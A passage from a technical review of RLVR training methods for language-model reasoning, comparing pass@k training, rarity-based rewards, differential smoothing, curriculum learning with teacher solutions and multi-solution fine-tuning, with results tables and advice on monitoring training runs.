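The benefit was large for the 7-billion-parameter model and small for the 32-billion-parameter one. Much of the difference seems to come from code-breaking puzzles. The smaller model solved 1.2% of these after ordinary training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both. The larger model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training may therefore help most when a model is stuck on something it can nearly do. The two-stage models also had an extra round of training, which could explain part of their lead.

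The method can't help much with extremely rare successes. The weight never exceeds k, and a question with a success probability of 1 in 10,000 still yields no correct answer in 99.7% of groups of 32. The method also treats all correct answers to a question alike, so although it shifts effort towards hard questions, it does not favour an unusual solution to a question the model already solves another way.

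### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

A reward that protects unusual solutions has to score correct answers differently from one another. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied this in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a mathematical proof. They ranked the correct proofs in each training group by probability under the starting model, and found that GRPO had usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest.

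Their remedy ranks all G answers in a group by the current model's probability, with rank 0 for the most likely. Wrong answers still earn 0, while a correct answer earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

In a group of 32 proofs, a correct proof receives a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely in the group and 0.99 if it is the least likely. Suppose half the proofs are correct and the correct ones are spread evenly through the ranking. The average reward is then about 0.44, so the least likely correct proof scores 0.56 above average and the most likely one 0.31 above. If 31 of the 32 are correct, the average is about 0.84, and the most likely proof scores below it despite being correct. Training then makes that proof less likely, which may explain why the method slightly lowered accuracy with one or two attempts.

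He and colleagues also tried making two or three passes over each batch of answers instead of one. Likely answers soon reach GRPO's clipping limit, so later passes mostly affect rare ones. The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each version solved at least once, with 32 attempts per theorem during a single pass through the data.

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
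| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| Rarity reward | 8,023 |
| Rarity reward and two passes | 8,065 |

The last three versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong as ordinary GRPO's. On its own, this penalty kept pass@k from falling at large k but didn't substantially improve on the starting model, so it doesn't explain the whole gain.

The rarity reward adds little computation because GRPO already calculates the probabilities it needs. A second pass of updates adds more, raising the time per batch from about 190 to 260 seconds. Generating and checking a batch took about 120 seconds, and each pass took 70. Training became unstable with four passes.

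Lean suits this reward unusually well because it rejects every invalid proof. If a checker tests only the final number, a rare "correct" answer is more likely to be a lucky guess, and the reward would reinforce it. An answer may also be unlikely only because it is long or oddly worded. In one experiment, rewarding varied text reduced the number of mathematical approaches, so developers should count different methods separately.

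### Smoothing the correct answers but not the errors

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, use probabilities instead of ranks. If q(y) is the starting model's probability for an answer, a correct answer earns

1 − γ ln q(y)

where γ sets the strength of the effect. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so rarer answers earn more. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum changes the ratio between two correct answers from q(a)/q(b) to

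(q(a)/q(b))^(1 − γ/β)

If γ is half of β, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. Typicality bias does the reverse, raising the same ratio to a power above 1.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers matters. Suppose a model gives correct answer A a probability of 9% and correct answer B 1%, and spreads the remaining 90% evenly over 9,000 wrong answers. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the optimum is as follows.

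| | No bonus | Bonus for all answers | Bonus for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| B | 9% | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong answers | 6% | 60% | 1% |

Each wrong answer is rare, so a bonus for every rare answer mostly rewards errors. B hardly gains from it.

This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether to raise or lower entropy. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus for all unlikely answers improved results on Countdown, where many problems have several solutions, but did worse than ordinary GRPO on MATH500. A penalty for unlikely answers had the opposite effects. Their own method improved pass@1 and pass@k on every model and task they tested, with gains of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024. They also report that the rarity reward from the Lean experiments did not work well for ordinary mathematical reasoning.

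The full version also changes the rewards for wrong answers, in the opposite direction, so that errors become more concentrated. This is harmless if a checker rejects errors, but it could hurt majority voting, which does worse when more of the wrong answers are the same.

### Problems the model never solves

When every answer in a group fails, pass@k training and rewards for rare correct answers provide no learning signal, and replay has no saved correct answer to reuse.

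An exploration bonus, which adds reward for unusual answers, would still produce an update, but that update would favour the most unusual failure regardless of which came closest to a solution. The bonus can help only if the extra variety produces a success, which the ordinary reward can then reinforce. For hard problems this may take too long. If a solution needs three uncommon steps and the model takes each with a probability of 1%, it succeeds once in a million attempts. A bonus that doubles the probability of every step raises this to once in 125,000 attempts, but more than 99.99% of groups of eight still contain no success.

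A few worked solutions can supply the missing information. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers per training problem, three times over, and record how many attempts the model needs for its first success.
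2. Choose 20 to 43 problems, some that the model solves only after many attempts and some just beyond its reach. A teacher model writes a solution to each, and the model learns from them by supervised fine-tuning.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but also enough that the model sometimes solves.

The table gives pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Guided curriculum |
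|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Average | 49.0% | 48.5% | 58.8% |

Across the five models, there were 538 cases of a model failing a test problem in all 256 attempts. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, while 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were. On Qwen3 8B, however, ordinary RLVR scored higher than the curriculum on AIME 2025 and MATH500.

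The size of the gain is uncertain. In the paper's detailed results, three of the curriculum's fifteen pass@256 scores are ten points lower than in its main table. Using the lower scores reduces the average gain over the starting models from 9.8 points to 7.8. Cai and colleagues also did not test models that received only the teacher's solutions, so we don't know how much reinforcement learning added beyond those solutions.

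Some of the improvement may come from fixing answers that ran out of tokens or used a format that the checker rejected, rather than from new reasoning ability. The DeepSeek model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, which is implausibly low for a model distilled from a strong reasoning system. The teacher's solutions were structured and always ended with a boxed answer, so they could have fixed these faults without teaching any mathematics.

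The teacher supplies only 60 to 103 solutions per model over the whole run. Finding the right problems takes much more computation, because with about 1,950 training problems, the search in step 1 can require 1.5 million answers per round. A developer could avoid most of this sampling by starting with a small batch for every problem and sampling further only where that batch fails.

### Starting with several solutions per problem

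If a model begins RLVR with only one method, these techniques have few alternatives to preserve. Zhou and Li tested whether supervised fine-tuning could provide more. They used a solver to find the solutions to 8,000 Countdown problems, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to one, two, four or eight solutions per problem. They chose the solutions to cover different openings. After training, they drew 320 answers to each of 135 new problems.

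| Training | Correct at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 solution per problem | 12.0% | 85.6% | 47.1% |
| SFT, 2 solutions | 22.1% | 89.3% | 55.1% |
| SFT, 4 solutions | 33.3% | 91.6% | 70.9% |
| SFT, 8 solutions | 29.3% | 90.3% | 76.6% |
| GRPO, for comparison | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Coverage rose from 47.1% with one demonstrated solution to 76.6% with eight. The number of examples does not seem to explain the increase, because a version with four solutions and half as much training data reached 72.5%.

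These results show that supervised training can produce a broad model, but they don't show that the breadth survives later reinforcement learning. When Zhou and Li trained the four-solution model for another 500 steps with GRPO, its entropy fell, averaging 0.085 nats over the last 100 updates. This suggests that the model's answers had narrowed again, but Zhou and Li don't report its solution coverage after this stage.

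Evidence from a larger pipeline is more encouraging. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was tested on six mathematics benchmarks after each of its SFT, DPO and RLVR stages. From SFT to RLVR, first-attempt accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%. The entropy of the first calculation, a measure of how differently the solutions begin, fell only from 1.19 to 1.14 nats. In a Qwen model that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, it fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats. The two models differ in much more than their starting breadth, so the comparison doesn't show that broad SFT protected Olmo. A direct test would teach one copy of a model a single solution per problem and another copy several, run the same RLVR on both, then compare their coverage.

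### What to watch during a run

A developer needs a fixed set of test questions and a record of the model's success rate on each one at every evaluation. They should calculate average accuracy and pass@k at a large k from the same samples. They can use attained gain and unrecovered loss to tell whether the model is learning nothing new or forgetting as fast as it learns.

Such checks are practical if they are occasional. Drawing 64 answers to each of 500 questions produces 32,000 answers, about as many as 60 training steps produce with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question. A check every few hundred steps would therefore add modestly to the number of answers generated.

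Developers can record, without extra work, the share of training questions whose groups contain both right and wrong answers. But this share falls both when the model masters questions and when it forgets how to solve them, so developers should count all-right and all-wrong groups separately. An all-wrong group on a question the model used to solve is a warning sign, though a single one may be due to chance.

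Training methods are best judged by whether the model solves more questions, or finds more valid solutions, within the sampling budget, and by how much first-attempt accuracy it loses. Higher token entropy alone doesn't show improvement, because the added randomness may go into wording or errors. Chen and colleagues added an entropy bonus to ordinary RLVR at three strengths. The strongest made the model collapse, and the weaker ones did worse than pass@k training and lost performance as training continued. In pass@k training, entropy rose without any bonus after about 200 steps.

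When to stop training depends on how people will use the model. If first-attempt accuracy is still rising while pass@k falls, more training may help a user who asks once but harm a system that samples many answers and checks them. If accuracy has levelled off and pass@k keeps falling over several evaluations, there is little reason to continue. In the PPO run on Countdown, the checkpoint at step 150 was better than the final one at step 275 on every measure that Zhou and Li report. The earlier checkpoint was correct on a single attempt 32.3% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the final one. It also solved more problems within 256 attempts (45.7% compared with 38.5%) and covered more of the solutions (15.2% compared with 11.1%).

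Developers can use such a checkpoint only if they saved it. They should choose it on one set of questions and confirm the choice on another. Resuming from it with the same settings would probably cause the same losses again, so they could lower the learning rate or add replay, including correct answers saved from the abandoned part of the run. In Shen and colleagues' mathematics experiments, ordinary GRPO collapsed at the two highest learning rates tested, and a KL penalty did not reliably prevent this, but training with replay stayed stable.
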